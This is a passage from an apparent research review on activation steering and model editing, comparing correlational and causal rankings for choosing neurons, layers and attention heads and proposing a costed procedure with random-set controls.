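Cho and colleagues' results show that a correlational ranking can be good enough for some edits. They did not try a gradient estimate or any other signed causal ranking, so their results don't show whether a correlational ranking works as well as a causal one.

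### When the rankings agree

A simple linear model shows what agreement requires. Suppose the behaviour $y$ is a weighted sum of many quantities, some of them units and some of them anything else that affects the output, and that none of them acts through another. Let $\beta_i$ be the effect of adding 1 to unit $i$, $s_i$ its standard deviation, $s_y$ the standard deviation of $y$, and $\rho_{ij}$ the correlation between quantities $i$ and $j$. The unit's correlation with the behaviour is then

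$$r_i = \frac{\beta_i s_i}{s_y} + \sum_{j \neq i} \rho_{ij}\,\frac{\beta_j s_j}{s_y}$$

The first term is the unit's own effect when its activity changes by one standard deviation. The second comes from everything else that varies with the unit. In the earlier three-unit example, the correlation of 0.89 for the cause $c$ came entirely from the first term, and the correlation of 0.85 for the inert copy $u$ came entirely from the second. If the second term is close to zero for every unit, ranking by correlation is the same as ranking by the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

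Varied prompts help because they shrink $\rho_{ij}$. If each topic, length and source of questions contributes as many examples with the behaviour as without it, units that respond only to topic, length or source lose most of their correlation. Having few copies of the signal helps for the same reason, but choosing better prompts doesn't reduce the number of copies.

Recording activity at the tokens where the edit will act also helps. Cho and colleagues adapted three rival steering methods to use activity recorded during generation, and report that all three improved.

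Finally, the model should have one dominant pathway from the unit to the output, so that the rest of the network doesn't undo the edit. The one or two neurons behind the true-or-false verdicts that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu studied are a good example, since researchers first noticed them by their activity. In *Stories in Space* (2026), by contrast, steering a single layer where probe accuracy was near its peak shifted the representation there, but the shift disappeared within a few layers and the output did not change. Steering a range of layers did change the output.

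### Choosing a layer by correlation

The best recent results for correlation concern the choice of layer, which a researcher has to make before steering with a difference of means. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, project the training activations at each layer onto that layer's steering direction and measure how far apart the two classes are:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\big)}}$$

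Here $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the projections of examples with and without the behaviour. The score requires no extra runs, because the researcher already collected these activations to build the steering vector.

The experiments covered five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths means testing 110 steered configurations. Searching only the three layers with the highest $d'$ takes 15, and on multiple-choice questions it recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement. The layer with the highest $d'$ alone recovered 83%. Hallucination was the main exception. In Gemma 2 9B, the top three layers raised the target behaviour from 32% to 76%, but the best layer raised it to 96%.

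For open-ended answers, the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 89% of the best improvement when the ranking used activations averaged over the whole response, but only 33% when it used activations from the last token, which comes after everything the edit is meant to change.

I find this fairly convincing as a way to save compute. Hundia and colleagues chose layers and strengths on validation data, reported results on separate test prompts, and excluded settings that often produced garbled text. But they compared their choice only with the best layer, not with three random layers or a fixed middle layer, so it is unclear how much of the 97% a simpler rule would have achieved. Layer choice can matter. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering Llama 8B at layer 15 improved performance, while steering at some other layers had no effect and at others made it worse.

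Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, reach the opposite conclusion for models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes for emotion worked best at the last of 28 layers. Steering towards joy there raised the rated probability of joy by 0.02, the same increase as steering in a random direction. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares this with steering four earlier layers together. The best single-layer comparison is with layer 18, where the increase was 0.15 and its 95% interval just included zero. The last layer is an unpromising place to steer because no later layer can build on the change, a limitation that probe accuracy cannot measure.

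Results in speech recognition are mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce three models' errors on groups of speakers they transcribe less accurately. At each layer, they measured how well a probe could identify a speaker's group and how much steering towards a better-transcribed group reduced errors.

For speakers' sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit was 0.004. Probes worked best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for probes and 12 for steering. The correlation was 0.51 in a second HuBERT experiment on age and −0.29 for a second steering direction in Whisper.

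The correlation may be near zero partly because there was little to predict. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 9.9 between the two age groups in HuBERT. In 22 follow-up runs, no steering setting lowered a group's error rate by as much as 0.7 points. With effects that small, noise could hide a real relationship between layers. The positive results are also less certain than their p-values of 0.001 and 0.011 suggest, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and so are not independent observations.

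One run on Wav2Vec2 shows why the test has to include the final behaviour. Steering raised the share of male speakers' recordings that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%. Transcription errors rose by 0.1 points, and by the last layer the probe's classifications were almost back to normal.

### When the causal score is for a different edit

Causal scores can also fail to predict an edit, if they come from a different intervention. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer produces "Seattle". It then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's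 probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

They then used ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the fact with a false one. Across 652 facts, editing did not work best at the layers with large tracing effects, although it should have if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the edit's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for this edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

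That test had little variation for tracing to predict, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer for the same noised sentence, the task most similar to tracing.

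Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information that the model adds at other layers. Tracing measures which activations can restore the answer, but editing requires knowing where new weights can change it.

Later work found the same problem with attention heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca 7B with 16 heads. With the usual difference-of-means edit, heads with accurate probes did far better than random ones ($p \approx 10^{-8}$). But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well. They also trained edits for 24 random heads individually. Five heads worked about as well as training all the attention layers, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

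So a ranking can be useful for one edit and nearly irrelevant to another. Part of the probe's advantage may come from using the same activations to choose the heads and build the steering vectors, since a head with a poor probe also tends to get a noisy vector. A trained edit does not depend on that vector. This fits the comparison by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, where patching clearly outperformed probes only when steering added the average difference.

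Locating units can help with editing. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of knowledge editing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) report large gains over random selection, although one of its experiments conflicts with this result. It suggests that the MLP components behind factual knowledge keep their roles during further training, while the components behind skills, mostly attention heads, are more likely to change roles.

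### A combined procedure

A researcher can narrow the search with scores that take little compute, then use most of the available compute for the edit itself. Suppose they want to change a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons, with 100 prompts for discovery.

1. **Score every neuron with both cheap methods, and shortlist the top 200 from each.** The two methods make different mistakes. The gradient estimate can miss neurons whose effects are saturated or nearly cancel, and correlation can miss neurons whose activity hardly varies. One forward and one backward pass per prompt supply both scores.

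2. **Add 100 random neurons from the rest.** If a researcher tests only the shortlist, as Yan and Yao did with their 256 heads, nobody can tell whether the excluded units matter. A small sample is a weak check, though. Even if none of the 100 has an effect, about 3% of the remaining neurons, or some 13,500, could still have one. The researcher should therefore also divide the rest into 100 random groups and ablate each group. If one group has a large effect, repeatedly halving it will usually find the neurons responsible, unless their effects cancel.

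3. **Apply the planned edit to each candidate.** If the plan is to triple a neuron's activity, the test should triple it, because neither ablation nor a gradient reliably predicts the effect of such a large change.

4. **Choose $k$ and the strength on 100 validation prompts.** This step alters the neurons together, so it also catches duplicates and neurons that work against each other. Six set sizes and four strengths give 24 combinations. If all 24 had the same true success rate of 50%, the best could look about 10 points better by luck.

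5. **Test the chosen set once on 100 fresh prompts, alongside 99 layer-matched random sets.** Fresh prompts remove that luck from the estimate, and the random sets, altered at the same strength, control for general disruption. If the chosen set beats all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

6. **Measure side effects in steps 4 and 5.** Otherwise the search will favour strong edits that damage the model. Here, each configuration also runs on 100 neutral passages.

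If one backward pass counts as two runs, the total is:

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cheap scores | 100 forward and 100 backward passes | 300 |
| Planned edit on single neurons | 500 neurons × 100 prompts | 50,000 |
| Ablating groups of the remaining neurons | 100 groups × 100 prompts | 10,000 |
| Choosing $k$ and strength | (24 combinations + unaltered) × 200 prompts | 5,000 |
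| Final test | (chosen set + unaltered + 99 random sets) × 200 prompts | 20,200 |
| **Total** | | **85,500** |

At 100 runs per second, this takes about 14 minutes. Applying the edit to every neuron separately on the same 100 prompts would take 45.9 million runs, or more than five days. There are few enough attention heads to test them all without a shortlist.

These figures apply when one forward pass is enough to measure the behaviour, for example through the probability of a fixed answer. If the last two stages instead require the model to write 200-token responses, they take about seven hours at the same speed. Using 19 random sets instead of 99 cuts this to about two and a half hours but raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.05.

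As a check on the correlational ranking, the researcher can also put the neurons with the highest correlations through the last two stages as a separate set. If they change the behaviour as much as the causally chosen set, with no more side effects, the correlational ranking was good enough for this edit. The researcher may then be able to skip the single-neuron tests for similar edits.

For edits that add a direction, Bourrel and colleagues recommend further controls: random directions of the same length, the opposite direction, and directions computed from shuffled labels or from two halves of the same class. A direction from shuffled labels is particularly useful because it is computed the same way as the real one but carries no information about the behaviour.

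Comparisons are fairest when the edits have equal side effects. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure how much an edit changes the model's next-token probabilities after neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unsteered}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$N$ is the set of sentences, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They adjusted the strength of each edit until $K$ reached the same small value, so no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering. The best directions for steering tended to be closer to the plain difference of means.

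Sadeghi and Becker point out that edits that disturb neutral text equally may not disturb other text equally. A test of side effects should therefore include prompts that resemble the target prompts but call for the opposite response. For an edit meant to increase refusals, these would be safe requests that sound dangerous.
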